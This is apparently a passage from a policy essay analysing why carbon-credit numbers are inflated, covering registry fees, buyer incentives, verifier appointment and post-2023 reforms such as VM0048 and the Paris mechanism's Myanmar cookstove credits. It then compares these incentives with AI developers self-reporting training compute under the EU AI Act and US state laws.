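ACR (2026), a US registry, issues credits for free but charges 30 cents to activate each one, which the holder must do before selling or retiring it. Gold Standard charges for each credit issued, while Verra charges 23 cents for each tonne claimed. Verra used to charge for the credits it approved, and says it changed this to encourage accurate, well-documented claims.

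The new levy is a weak deterrent. A developer who adds 50,000 doubtful tonnes to a claim pays an extra $11,500. If Verra approved those tonnes, they would sell for about $306,500 at $6.13 per tonne, the average price in the first half of 2026. Before any later penalties, adding them is profitable on average if the chance of approval is above 4%.

Verra gains little by approving an excessive claim, but it has a financial reason to keep a generous methodology because developers would claim fewer tonnes under a stricter one. Cabiyo and Field describe this conflict for registries in general. At Verra's rate, the 26.7 million cookstove credits that Gill-Wiehl and colleagues examined would bring in $6.1 million, while the 2.9 million tonnes they consider real would bring in $0.7 million. Fees don't decide everything, since Verra has replaced some generous methodologies with stricter ones. A registry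 also eventually loses fees if buyers stop trusting it.

Intermediaries also earn by volume. The CBL exchange charges 5 cents for each Verra credit traded, according to Xpansiv's *CBL Fee Schedule* (2026). But some brokers now recalculate a project's credits with more cautious assumptions and sell fewer of them, which Cabiyo and Field call "rightsizing". They note that nobody independently audits these recalculations, and that the method can't make credits valid if the project would have happened anyway.

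### What buyers chose

Most corporate climate claims, such as "carbon neutral" and "net zero", rely on credits to some extent, according to *Understanding the Use of Carbon Credits by Companies*. *The negligible role of carbon offsetting in corporate climate strategies* (Stolz and Probst, 2025) examines the role credits play in the strategies of 89 large airlines, carmakers, and oil and gas companies. These companies retired about a quarter of all voluntary credits in 2022.

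One study found no significant relationship between the number of credits a company retired and either its past emission cuts or the ambition of its targets. The five largest users of credits spent the equivalent of about 1% of their capital expenditure on them. EasyJet spent the most by this measure, the equivalent of 2.7%, and covered 78% of its emissions. Many companies passed the cost on to customers. Airlines offered credits to passengers at checkout, and oil companies sold fuel with credits included.

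Stolz and Probst conclude that companies bought credits mainly in response to outside pressure, to maintain or restore their legitimacy. They infer this motive from the companies' spending, and their sample of 89 could miss a small effect on emissions. They also cite earlier research showing that large buyers tend to choose cheap, low-quality credits. In a survey by Climate Impact Partners, which sells credits, 90% of buyers reported business gains (*Carbon credits move into the Boardroom as Nine in Ten Buyers Report*, 2026). A company can make such gains even if the tonnes aren't real, as long as its customers believe they are.

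Buyers still mostly retire credits that rating agencies consider doubtful. In the second quarter of 2026, only 27% of the rated credits they retired were graded BBB or better, according to Sylvera (2026). Wind, hydropower and other renewable projects, which often don't need the revenue from credits, supplied 31% of all retired credits. But buyers' choice is limited, because only 29% of the rated credits issued in the first half of the year were BBB or better. Sylvera also reports that low-rated and unrated credits make up most of the unsold surplus, which suggests that some buyers avoid them.

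### If buyers paid the verifiers

If buyers chose and paid the verifiers and nothing else changed, some reported numbers would probably fall. A verifier could then report missing stoves without losing a client, and the buyer would have little reason to protect the project developer because it could buy credits elsewhere.

However, the buyer would have little reason to reward the verifier for being strict. If a verifier cuts a project's claim from 100,000 credits to 50,000, the buyer pays that project half as much and buys the other 50,000 elsewhere at the same price, which leaves it no better off and with more paperwork. If every verifier were strict, credits would become scarcer and all buyers would pay more. A buyer that wants only to claim it has offset its emissions would therefore prefer a quick, cheap audit, and verifiers competing for its business would learn to provide one. They would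 also still have to accept the generous figures that methodologies allow.

The buyer of a carbon credit receives a serial number but never takes delivery of the tonne, and so cannot weigh it. A miller who orders 1,000 tonnes of wheat and receives 118, the same proportion as in the forest project, sees the shortfall on the scales and refuses to pay for the rest. Jim Kohm, an official at the US Federal Trade Commission, says in *Carbon Offsets* that people buy offsets on faith.

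Buyers of inflated carbon credits can't see the shortfall and usually aren't harmed by it. They therefore have less reason to support independent checks than patients have to support independent testing of medicines. A patient can't measure the dose in a pill either, but wants it to be right because a wrong dose could harm them.

### Better-rated credits cost more

Some buyers appear to care about accuracy, since they pay more for higher-rated forest credits than for lower-rated ones that support the same claim. In the second quarter of 2026, forest-protection credits rated BBB or better sold for $8.40 on average and those rated BB or worse for $1.82, according to Sylvera. The gap had grown to $6.58 from $2.47 a year earlier. Across all project types, MSCI's *Carbon Credits Come of Age in 2025* puts the premium for higher-rated credits at around 360% at the end of 2025.

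Suppose that 80% of the better-rated forest credits are real and 10% of the others. A real tonne then costs $10.50 through the better-rated credits and $18.20 through the cheaper ones. Some buyers seem to want real tonnes, and they should pay the premium for the better-rated credits. Others seem to want only to retire one credit for each tonne they emit, and they save $6.58 per credit by buying the cheaper ones.

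The premium is the strongest evidence against the condition, but it has weaknesses. Sylvera and MSCI both sell ratings, so they benefit if people believe that ratings affect prices. Better-rated credits may also sell for more because they are newer or accepted in more compliance schemes. The premium is also recent. In a 2023 presentation, BeZero Carbon, another rating agency, called the historical correlation between price and quality poor. As late as December 2025, Sylvera judged in *The Gap Between Carbon Credit Quality and Carbon Credit Value* that the market was better at defining quality than at pricing it.

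A buyer who pays for a good rating may still not get an accurate number. Carbon Market Watch's *Rating the Raters* (2023) summarises a comparison of four rating agencies by the consultancy Perspectives Climate Group. Ecomapua, a forest project in Brazil, had a high rating from Sylvera but low ones from BeZero and Calyx Global. The agencies also treated additionality differently. Calyx and Renoster could give only their lowest grade to a project that probably would have happened anyway, while BeZero could give it the fourth-lowest of eight.

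Rating agencies naturally disagree to some extent, because they are judging a baseline that nobody can observe. But a company can then quote whichever agency rates its credits highest, so ratings can provide a defence against criticism as well as help buyers who want to know the truth. Carbon Market Watch urged buyers not to disregard the stricter agencies.

### Lawsuits and the fall in demand

Businesses increasingly face accusations of greenwashing in court over their use of offsets, according to Carbon Brief's *In-depth Q&A*. A company that fears this should pay for better credits when

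extra cost of better credits < reduction in the chance of exposure × cost of exposure

A company that needs a million forest credits would pay an extra $6.58 million for the better ones. If a scandal would cost the company $50 million, the better credits are worth buying only if they reduce the chance of a scandal by more than 13 percentage points. A company that consumers have never heard of might lose only $5 million, so the better credits wouldn't be worth the extra money even if they prevented a scandal that was otherwise certain.

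The company can also stop making the claim. Cabiyo and Field report that some buyers check projects more carefully or buy extra credits to allow for poor quality, but others keep their purchases quiet, a practice known as "green hushing". Silence protects the company's reputation but doesn't make the credits more accurate. The law may not require accuracy either. Kohm said in 2009 that a seller could legally offer an offset that wasn't additional, as long as it made this clear.

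The market's fall in 2023 is harder to interpret. West and colleagues published evidence of inflated forest credits in 2020, yet the market peaked the following year and fell sharply only around the time newspapers reported the problem. This suggests that buyers feared publicity more than inaccuracy, although many may not have known about the research.

The companies that use the credits also reacted less than the fall in market value suggests. MSCI finds that retirements stayed fairly stable from 2022 and in 2025 matched the record set in 2021. Its estimate of the market's value, which excludes resale, stayed at around $1.4 billion a year. Much of the $1.1 billion fall in 2023 may therefore have been in trading between intermediaries, who lose money if credits fall in price before they can sell them.

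Sylvera, which uses a different set of registries, finds that retirements fell 9% in the first half of 2026 from a year earlier. Shell accounted for about two-thirds of the decline. Some large buyers had left before the scandal. Delta Air Lines and easyJet, the two largest offsetters in Stolz and Probst's sample, ended their big programmes in 2022, and easyJet said it would spend the money on reducing its own emissions instead.

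### When a buyer wants accuracy

A buyer wants an accurate number when it has to make up for any shortfall. The companies that retired Kariba's 10.3 million excess credits didn't have to replace them, because those credits remain valid. If replacement had been required, a cheap credit with an inflated baseline would have been a risky purchase, and the companies would have had a reason to pay for a strict audit beforehand.

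A legal duty to hold credits doesn't by itself give buyers a reason to want an accurate number. An airline that must meet its obligations under CORSIA needs credits that regulators accept, and any quality beyond that is an extra cost. Sylvera estimates that the credits ready for use cover only about 23% of what airlines will need for the scheme's first phase, so airlines would gain from looser rules. In July 2026 the EU proposed removing its additional quality criteria for that phase (Yadav, 2026, *EU proposes removing additional CORSIA credit quality criteria for Phase 1*).

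Some buyers seem to want credits that represent real tonnes. In the first half of 2026, companies publicly agreed to buy 21.5 million tonnes' worth of future credits for $2.25 billion, or about $105 a tonne, when a credit on the spot market cost about $6. A company that only wanted a cheap claim would be unlikely to pay that much. The price alone doesn't prove that the buyers care about accuracy, though, because many of these deals pay for removing carbon from the air, which is expensive however carefully it is counted. This part of the market also depends heavily on Microsoft, which accounted for 89% of the volume in such deals in the first half of 2025 and then cut its new commitments by 82%. The other buyers' commitments grew by 73%, to 12 million tonnes.

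Even a careful buyer can lose its reason to want an accurate number once it has used the credits. A strict audit before the purchase can save the buyer from a bad deal, but another audit after it has retired the credits and published its claim can only confirm that claim or embarrass the buyer.

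## Reforms since the scandals and what they change

Since 2023, registries have responded to the scandals mainly by rewriting their rules. They have also taken control of some of the data away from project developers and begun to supervise verifiers more closely. Very few have changed who chooses and pays the verifier.

### A forest baseline that the project developer doesn't set

Verra released VM0048, its new methodology for forest-protection projects, in November 2023. It starts from a whole jurisdiction, such as Peru or a Brazilian state, instead of a reference region that the project developer picks. Verra takes the jurisdiction's average yearly forest loss over the past ten years and discounts it for uncertainty. Outside data providers then map the risk of clearing across the jurisdiction, using past clearing and the distance to roads, rivers and towns. A project's baseline is the part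 of the expected loss that the map places in its forest. Calyx Global's *VM0048 after two years* (2026) compares this to slicing a single pie, since one forest can get a larger share only if others get less.

Suppose the invented forest project lies in a state with an expected loss of 40,000 hectares a year, and the map assigns 1.25% of that loss to the project's forest. The baseline is then 500 hectares rather than the 2,000 the developer forecast. If the observed loss is 300 hectares, the project earns 80,000 credits instead of 680,000. The lower figure is correct if the forest would have lost 500 hectares without the project.

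But clearing across the state may have been falling. If the state would have lost only 30,000 hectares this year without the project, the project's forest would have lost 375 hectares. In that case, the project saved 75 hectares, or 30,000 tonnes, but it still receives 80,000 credits.

The project developer still chooses the figure for carbon per hectare and measures how much forest disappears while the project runs. Verra is building a remote monitoring system that could one day take over some of the forest-loss measurement, but its main purpose is to detect carbon released later.

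Calyx, which rates carbon credits, finds that Verra's maps agree closely with its own assessments. Both use many of the same variables and could miss the same things, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Calyx also points out that the maps treat a well-protected state reserve like any other forest on the edge of a cleared area. It says that VM0048 doesn't fully account for the maps' uncertainty, while Verra says that the discount does. The discount reduces the total, but it doesn't correct errors in how the maps divide that total between places.

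Project developers can still lobby over the maps. Verra revised the draft baselines for the Brazilian states of Pará and Mato Grosso after developers complained that the drafts were too conservative, according to Fastmarkets' *Verra delays crucial VM0048 baselines*. The revisions may well have corrected real mistakes, but they also contributed to delays. VM0048 did not become fully operational in those two states until June 2025 (Carbon Pulse, *Verra operationalises flagship REDD+ methodology in first two jurisdictions*, 2025).

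All 97 existing projects of this type must switch to VM0048 at their first verification after the map for their jurisdiction has been available for six months. Some submitted requests before that deadline, so the tonnes in those requests keep the old baseline. Of nine verifications pending in Peru and the Brazilian states of Amazonas, Acre and Rondônia in April 2026, Calyx expected only three to use the new maps.

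Calyx also compared the old baselines of 15 established Brazilian projects with the new maps and found that the projects could receive about 40% fewer credits on average. Almost half could lose 50% or more and some at least 90%, while a few could gain slightly. Whether a 40% cut is enough depends on how inflated these projects' credits were. The typical project in Swinfield and colleagues' synthesis had claimed about four times its real reduction, so that cut would still leave it with about 2.4 times as many credits as its real reduction justified.

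These are forecasts. As of April 2026, Verra had not yet issued any credits under VM0048, and no independent evaluation of such credits seems to have appeared since.

### The Core Carbon Principles

ICVCM created the Core Carbon Principles as a quality standard for the voluntary market. Credits issued under a methodology it has approved can carry its label. The label therefore shows that ICVCM approved the rules behind a credit, but not whether a particular project developer's survey was honest.

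VM0048 passed, as did Verra's new methodologies for cookstoves and tree planting. The first labelled credits for improved forest management came in December 2025 (Verra, 2025), and the first for cookstoves in February 2026 (Verra, 2026).

| Methodology | Activity | ICVCM's decision | First credits |
|---|---|---|---|
| VM0045 | Improved forest management | Approved | 18,326 with the label, December 2025 |
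| VM0050 | Cookstoves | Approved | February 2026, Nigeria; number not announced |
| VM0047 | Tree planting | Approved | 230,120, April 2026 |
| VM0048 | Forest protection | Approved | None by April 2026 |
| AMS-II-G | Cookstoves | Rejected | An older CDM methodology, already in wide use |

In October 2026 Verra also approved the first credits under a new rice methodology, VM0051, for a project in India that claims to have avoided over 210,000 tonnes of emissions (Food Online's *Verra Approves First Credits Under Rice Methodology*). With the amounts in the table, this brings the total to about 460,000 credits, roughly as many as buyers retired on an average day in 2025. The true total is higher, because this figure leaves out the Nigerian credits and any later batches. Still, the new rules have so far affected only a small part of the market, and nobody seems to have independently tested whether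 these credits represent real reductions.

It isn't clear how much VM0050's stricter measurement reduces the number of credits. The Nigerian project is expected to cut emissions by more than 1.6 million tonnes a year, but Verra hasn't said how many credits the project would have earned under the old rules.

### The dissent over forests

Four of the 26 members of ICVCM's expert panel publicly opposed the approval of VM0048. ICVCM replied that it had followed the correct process, and Verra answered each objection, including the two that matter most for over-crediting.

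Verra thinks project developers choosing where to work are unlikely to know the risk of clearing better than its maps do, and that over-crediting in one place cancels out under-crediting in another. Imagine two forests, each with a baseline of 500 hectares of clearing. Without protection, one would lose 200 hectares and the other 800. The errors cancel if both forests become projects, but if only the safer one does, its baseline is 300 hectares too high and no under-crediting offsets it.

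Verra gave a better answer to similar criticism from the Carbon Credit Quality Initiative, saying that the baseline usually isn't known before a project begins and that developers also have to consider local communities and regulations. This is a good defence of the 97 existing projects but a weaker one for new projects, whose developers can look at the published map before they choose a forest. Government-led programmes largely avoid the problem because they cover a whole jurisdiction. Verra approved its first in June 2026 (Carbon Pulse, *Verra approves first jurisdictional and nested REDD+ carbon programme*, 2026).

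The other objection is that a ten-year average is too high where deforestation is falling. If clearing falls steadily by 5% a year, the average of the past ten years is about 50% higher than the average loss over the six years that the baseline lasts, before any discount. (If clearing rises by 5% a year, the baseline is about a third too low.)

Verra replies that deforestation doesn't fall without investment, and that where it has fallen, forest-protection programmes and related efforts were usually already under way. It also notes, correctly, that deforestation in Brazil has risen and fallen with politics. But in its answer to the Carbon Credit Quality Initiative, Verra attributes declines to government action as well as to projects. A project shouldn't earn credits for a decline that a government achieved, as Brazil's government did after 2004. The next update will lower the baseline, but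 by then the project will have received up to six years of credits.

### The first credits under the Paris Agreement

The Paris Agreement Crediting Mechanism is the UN's successor to the CDM. Its Supervisory Body approves methodologies, registers projects, accredits verifiers and manages the registry. In February 2026 it approved the mechanism's first credits, for a project that distributes efficient cookstoves in Myanmar, according to UNFCCC's *UN carbon market approves first‑ever issuance of credits under the Paris Agreement* (2026). The Climate Change Foundation, a South Korean non-profit, coordinates the project, and Korean companies can use some of the credits in South Korea's emissions trading system.

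The Myanmar cookstove project began under the CDM and uses AMS-II-G, the methodology that ICVCM rejected. In 2025 Carbon Market Watch estimated that another cookstove project moving over from the CDM was set to receive 26 times too many credits. The Supervisory Body then required such projects to update their leakage factors and their figures for the share of wood that doesn't regrow. According to Carbon Market Watch's *Out of the frying pan, into the cookstove* (2026), the update cut the Myanmar project's credits by about 40%, from 1.1 million to just under 650,000. This is one of the few reforms whose effect on actual credits has been measured.

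The Supervisory Body's chair said the result ensured that "each credited tonne genuinely represents a tonne reduced". Carbon Market Watch thinks only about 90,000 of the credits do. It applied Gill-Wiehl and colleagues' method to the project's documents, and Carbon Market Watch's *Over-crediting analysis PoA 10471* (2026) gives the effect of each correction:

| Parameter corrected alone | Times over-credited |
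|---|---|
| Continued use of other stoves | 2.63 |
| Use of the new stove | 1.96 |
| Fuel consumption | 1.55 |
| Households that adopted the stove | 1.46 |
| Extra cooking because the new stove is cheaper to run | 1.28 |
| Share of wood not regrown, after the update | 1.20 |
| Emission factors | 0.44 |
| All together | 7.2 |

The update cut the over-crediting from about 12 times to 7.2, and changing that parameter further would reduce it little. Most of the remaining over-crediting depends on how households behaved. The corrections for adoption, use of the new stove and use of other stoves multiply to about 7.5, while the other four corrections multiply to about 1.05. So if families in Myanmar used the stoves as the project assumed, the number of credits would be about right.

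Like Gill-Wiehl and colleagues, Carbon Market Watch took its figures for household behaviour from research on other projects, and it gave no uncertainty range for them. Its estimate is therefore far from certain, which it acknowledges by calling the over-crediting "likely". But the project made no allowance for families that kept using other stoves, which is hard to defend.

Visiting kitchens could have helped settle the question, but the verifier made no visits because of the security situation. According to Global Forest Coalition's *Open Letter to the Article 6.4 Supervisory Body* (2026), it relied on 22 online interviews, only two of them with women, for a project that had distributed nearly a million stoves. In a response published by REDD-Monitor, the project's coordinator says that the verifier also reviewed monitoring data and sampling results, and that the rules allowed a remote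 audit in exceptional circumstances.

If many stoves were out of use, truthful answers from 22 randomly chosen households would be enough to reveal it, so the small number of interviews isn't the biggest problem. The interviews are much less informative if the project's staff helped choose the households or if only families with a working internet connection could take part. They also can't show how often a family still lights the old fire.

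Under the new mechanism's rules, clients still pay their verifiers, and the verifier still signs its contract with the project's participants. UNFCCC's *Draft Standard* for accreditation proposed stricter rules on independence and a contract clause requiring the project's owner to give the verifier full access. This clause helps when a client is obstructive, but not when the verifier can't travel safely.

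Much of the dispute concerns human rights. The project kept working with government departments after the 2021 military coup, and in October 2026 at least 130 organisations asked the Supervisory Body to suspend the credits and commission an independent assessment. The coordinator says that working with the departments doesn't mean endorsing Myanmar's leadership and that none of the money went to military activities, according to The Straits Times' *UN-approved carbon credit project in Myanmar under fire* (2026). Verra paused its own projects in Myanmar in September, citing sanctions and the country's international standing, and several Korean companies have withdrawn from the UN project. The Supervisory Body will consider the concerns in February 2027.

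More than 165 other projects are waiting to move from the CDM. *New Rules, Old Questions* (Arias, Kumbar and Yang, 2026) reports that the Supervisory Body approved two new cookstove methodologies on 9 October 2026. No results are available for either methodology.

### Scores for verifiers

Verra's supervision of verifiers is easier to assess now that Verra has published some results. Verra's *VVB Performance Monitoring Program (PMP)* describes a scorecard that each verifier receives at least once a year. To prepare it, Verra reviews the verifier's reports, watches some audits in person or remotely, and considers past sanctions and feedback from accreditation bodies.

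The scorecards are private. For reviews closed in 2025, Verra published summary figures by methodology, such as how many requests it approved and how many queries it raised for each verifier. It also published ratings by broad type of project, but these leave out verifiers that fell below the benchmark and those with no closed reviews. A project developer looking for a firm therefore can't tell a poor one from one without a record.

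Verifiers score well in the published figures when their reports satisfy Verra's reviewers, which should discourage sloppy work. But a verifier can still score well after approving an inflated claim if the documents are consistent, and one that persuades a client to drop a bad claim gets no credit in its approval rate, because the claim never reaches Verra. Verifiers also know when Verra's staff are watching an audit, whereas auditors in Gujarat had their readings secretly repeated. A better measure would compare the tonnes a verifier approved with an independent recount.

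A verifier that performs badly may have to explain the cause in writing and correct it, and a suspended verifier can't audit any Verra project until Verra reinstates it. Nobody seems to have published evidence on whether verifiers have approved fewer inflated claims since the scoring began in 2024.

Only the project developer has to replace excess credits, and this requirement has worked better with C-Quest, which cooperated, than with the developers of Kariba and the Chinese rice projects. If verifiers had to cover part of the shortfall, they would have more to lose by approving a doubtful claim, but some might stop auditing the riskiest types of project.

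### Who appoints the verifier

In December 2025 Transparency International U.S. called for an end to project developers choosing and paying their own auditors. It suggested that an independent body could assign auditors instead, for example at random from a qualified pool. It also wants registries to disclose failed verifications and repeated pairings of auditors and developers, which would make it easier to see whether developers drop strict auditors.

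Randomly assigning verifiers to projects would weaken their incentive to please developers, even if developers still paid them, because a favourable verdict would no longer help a verifier win its next job. It might not remove self-serving bias.

Verra had already rejected the idea of assigning verifiers itself when Renoster, a rating agency, proposed it. Verra said it might have to ask several firms in turn, because accreditation rules require a verifier to plan the work with the client before accepting it, and a firm may have no suitable staff free. It also said that prices differ between firms, and that an audit by a firm without local staff could cost twice as much.

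A registry could reduce both of these practical difficulties by drawing only from verifiers with free staff in the region, but the shortage of verifiers might make that pool very small. The dairy farm, with credits worth about $49,000 a year, might not survive a doubling of its audit costs, though a forest project selling hundreds of thousands of credits could probably afford it.

Like Isometric, the ecosystem restoration registry ERS already works differently. Its verifiers work under mandates from its own secretariat, according to ERS's *Validation and Verification Bodies Performance Evaluation*. The secretariat must also have access to all the project documents and data the verifiers reviewed, so it can check their work. Neither registry seems to have published how often its verifiers reject or reduce a claim, so there are no outcome data to show whether verifiers appointed this way approve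 more accurate numbers.

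## AI compute reports and who wants which number

Governments that regulate advanced AI also depend on a number that companies calculate about themselves. They use training compute to decide which AI developers must take extra safety measures, for reasons set out in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). Compute combines the size of a model and the amount of data it learned from into one figure, which developers can estimate fairly easily. They can also estimate it early, because they have to reserve chips for a large training run and so know roughly how much compute it will use before there is a finished model to test.

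The Commission still calls compute an "imperfect proxy" for what a model can do. A model trained only to play chess may use a great deal of compute and be useless for anything else. Better training methods can also produce a more capable model from the same compute, so a fixed threshold gradually goes out of date. The Commission can adjust its thresholds, and in October 2025 its research arm published studies that cover them, according to MLex's *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation* (2025).

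### The European threshold

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks.

The AI developer must also notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. The Commission expects developers to estimate their compute before the main training run, so the notification may be due before training begins. The notification gives the figure to two significant digits, such as 2.3 × 10²⁵, and explains the estimate. For models below the threshold, the Act requires developers to document the compute they used and show it on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. Some open-source models are exempt.

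The figure also determines who has the burden of proof. An AI developer whose model is above the threshold can argue that it isn't among the most advanced, but must supply the evidence. If a model is below the threshold, the Commission must show that it is among the most advanced before imposing the same duties.

As a rule, all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities counts, including compute used to generate private training data that the developer later discards. Safety tests and most exploratory research don't count, and neither does training a "parent" model whose outputs are used to train a smaller one. Suppose a developer trains a parent with 5 × 10²⁵ operations, uses 1 × 10²⁴ to generate outputs from it, and trains a smaller model on them with 8 × 10²⁴. The smaller model's total is 9 × 10²⁴, just below the threshold, although its parent is far above the threshold. An auditor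 who checked this total against the guidelines would find nothing wrong.

The guidelines also accept an estimate that is, in the AI developer's "best judgement", accurate to within 30%. An AI developer could honestly estimate 8 × 10²⁴ when the true figure was 1.04 × 10²⁵.

### The American state laws

California's law, SB 53, applies to AI developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. It uses compute only to define who is covered, according to its text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). When a developer releases such a model, it must publish a report that includes the release date, languages and intended uses, but the report need not state the compute. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and summaries of their risk assessments. The California State Assembly's analysis called the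 bill "very light-touch". Earlier proposals would have required third-party audits, according to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). It uses the same 10²⁶ definition. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, large AI developers must file a statement of their owners, addresses and contacts with a new state office. The law doesn't require them to report compute, but the office can require more information.

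Illinois went further in July 2026 with a law that requires large AI developers to retain an independent third party each year to audit their compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). This is the first such requirement in the US, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. The audit duty begins in January 2028, a year after the law takes effect (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

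| Law | Does the AI developer report its compute? | Who outside the company could check? | Who would pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, above 10²⁵; otherwise on request | AI Office | The Commission |
| California SB 53 | No | Nobody has a duty to | No arrangement |
| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | Only if the new office asks | The new office | Large AI developers, in shares set by the state |
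| Illinois act, audits from 2028 | Not one of its main duties | An independent auditor, if the audit covers compute | Probably the AI developer |

New York's large AI developers will pay for their supervisor but can't choose it or replace it with a more lenient one. In Illinois, an AI developer that retains its own auditor would normally choose and pay it, as in the carbon market. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audits as a move away from relying on companies' self-reports. But a compliance audit doesn't necessarily include a recount of compute, and a company that considers itself below the threshold has no reason to hire an auditor.

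### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office has been able to enforce the European rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate models, order a recall and impose fines. To check a compute figure, the Office would mainly have to ask for records, because an evaluation tests what a model can do, which is weak evidence of how much compute went into it.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, Euractiv reported in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Nobody seems to have published a case in which the Office recalculated an AI developer's compute.

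It may not have the staff to do so often. The evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began (Stan 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). A Pour Demain report recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030 (Lawfare, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*).

### A threshold instead of a price per tonne

A project developer who claims 10% more tonnes gets about 10% more credits to sell. An AI developer gains nothing from regulators by reporting 10% less compute unless that brings its total below a threshold. To fall below the European threshold, a company that used 3 × 10²⁶ operations would have to hide 97% of them, while one that used 1.1 × 10²⁵ would have to hide only about 9%, which is well within the permitted margin of error. Companies just above a threshold therefore have the strongest incentive to underreport.

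The maximum European fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Suppose that staying below the threshold saves a company €3 million. If its turnover is €100 million, the maximum fine is €15 million, and hiding the excess pays on average if the chance of that fine is below 20%. If its turnover is €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million, and the chance would have to be below 1%. Companies near the 10²⁵ threshold are the most tempted to hide the excess, but they are probably smaller than the leading ones, so the fine deters them least.

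New York's penalties are much lower. A large AI developer that fails to file a required document risks a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. Since the law counts a developer as large only if its revenue exceeds $500 million, the first penalty is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue.

### Who would like a high figure

An AI developer looking for investors or customers may want to show that it can afford an enormous training run, or it may want to look efficient. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, stated in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) that training the model took only 2.8 million hours of chip time, not counting earlier research and experiments. When investors noticed DeepSeek's cheap models in January 2025, the chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day. Chip sellers have good reason to prefer high figures, which support the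 idea that better models need more chips.

Companies that modify someone else's model also benefit if the compute figure for the original model is high. Under the Commission's guidelines, such a company takes on a provider's duties if its modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. A modification that uses 4 × 10²⁴ operations exceeds a third of 1.1 × 10²⁵ but not a third of 2 × 10²⁵. If the company can't find out the figure for a model with systemic risk, its cutoff is a third of 10²⁵, the lowest figure possible for a model above the systemic-risk threshold (Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*). So a company can take on these duties only because the original developer kept its figure secret.

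| Party | Figure it would prefer | Can it see the real one? |
|---|---|---|
| AI developer near a threshold | Low | Yes |
| AI developer seeking money or customers | High, or low if it is selling efficiency | Yes |
| AI developer guarding its methods | None | Yes |
| Cloud provider | Whatever keeps the customer | Partly, from its usage records |
| Chip seller | High | Knows what it sold, but not what buyers trained |
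| Investor | Accurate before investing, perhaps low afterwards | Only if the AI developer shares it |
| Company modifying the model | High | Only if the AI developer shares it |
| Rival | Accurate | No |
| Regulator | Accurate | In the EU, above the threshold; in the US states, not automatically |

Most of these preferences follow from what each party stands to gain, and nobody seems to have measured how strongly they affect reported figures. Some parties have mixed motives. A cloud provider could use its records to expose a false report, but doing so would reveal a paying customer's secrets, and several large cloud companies also invest in AI developers or train models themselves. An investor wants to know what its money will buy, but once it owns shares, it also benefits if the company avoids costly duties.

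A regulator needs an accurate compute figure because an error could leave a dangerous model unsupervised or burden a harmless one. Rivals want to know how much compute they need to keep up, and those that already have extra duties don't want a competitor to escape the same duties.

In the carbon market, no party to a sale loses if the number of credits is too high. The parties interested in AI compute reports want different numbers, and at least two of them want the true one, so there is no reason to expect all the errors to go in the same direction. But these parties can only keep the reported figure accurate if they can see it.

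### How much AI developers disclose

AI developers have a commercial reason not to publish their training compute. It is roughly proportional to model size multiplied by the amount of training data, so a rival that knows the compute and either of the other two figures can estimate the third.

Public disclosure has worsened by at least one measure. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores AI developers out of 100 for what they reveal about their flagship models. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and training compute was among the subjects companies were most secretive about. The 2025 edition added stricter questions and new companies, so the fall doesn't mean every company disclosed less.

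Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates undisclosed compute from clues such as the number of chips and the length of training. It considers even its more confident estimates accurate only to within about a factor of three. If it estimates 10²⁵ operations, the true figure could be anywhere from about 3 × 10²⁴ to 3 × 10²⁵. Outsiders can therefore tell when a model is far above a threshold, but they can't show that a company reporting a figure just below it has miscounted.

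### Who can contest the number

The Commission keeps the information it gathers confidential, partly to protect trade secrets. Companies that build on a general-purpose model can complain to the AI Office about the model's provider, but they must give reasons, which is difficult if they have never seen the compute figure. The Office also has an independent panel of 60 experts, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The panel can alert the Commission to a risky model regardless of how much compute its developer reports.

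Some employees know how many chips a training run used and for how long, so one with the training logs could expose a false figure that rivals could not challenge. The AI Office has opened a confidential channel for people who work with AI developers, and California and Illinois have their own whistleblower rules.

An AI developer may also contradict itself. If it tells investors that it used 2 × 10²⁵ operations but never notifies the Commission, anyone who knows both facts can ask why. The company might have a good answer, because the rules differ in which computation they count. For instance, the EU explicitly includes generating private training data, while SB 53 doesn't mention it. But if the investor presentation is private too, outsiders may not notice the discrepancy.

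A cluster of compute figures just below 10²⁵ would be a warning sign, like the dust readings that auditors in Gujarat reported just under the legal limit. But companies below the threshold don't have to notify anyone, so the AI Office would find the cluster only if it asked them for their documentation, and outsiders would not find it at all.

By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend to the state legislature whether to update the definitions that determine who the law covers. The department has to consider whether anyone other than the AI developer can verify that a model is covered. The legislature doesn't have to follow the recommendations.

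## Counterfactual claims and physical quantities

A carbon credit is a claim that a project kept a tonne of carbon dioxide out of the atmosphere or removed it. The claim is counterfactual because it depends on what would have happened without the project. An AI developer's compute figure is a claim about a physical quantity, the number of operations its chips performed.

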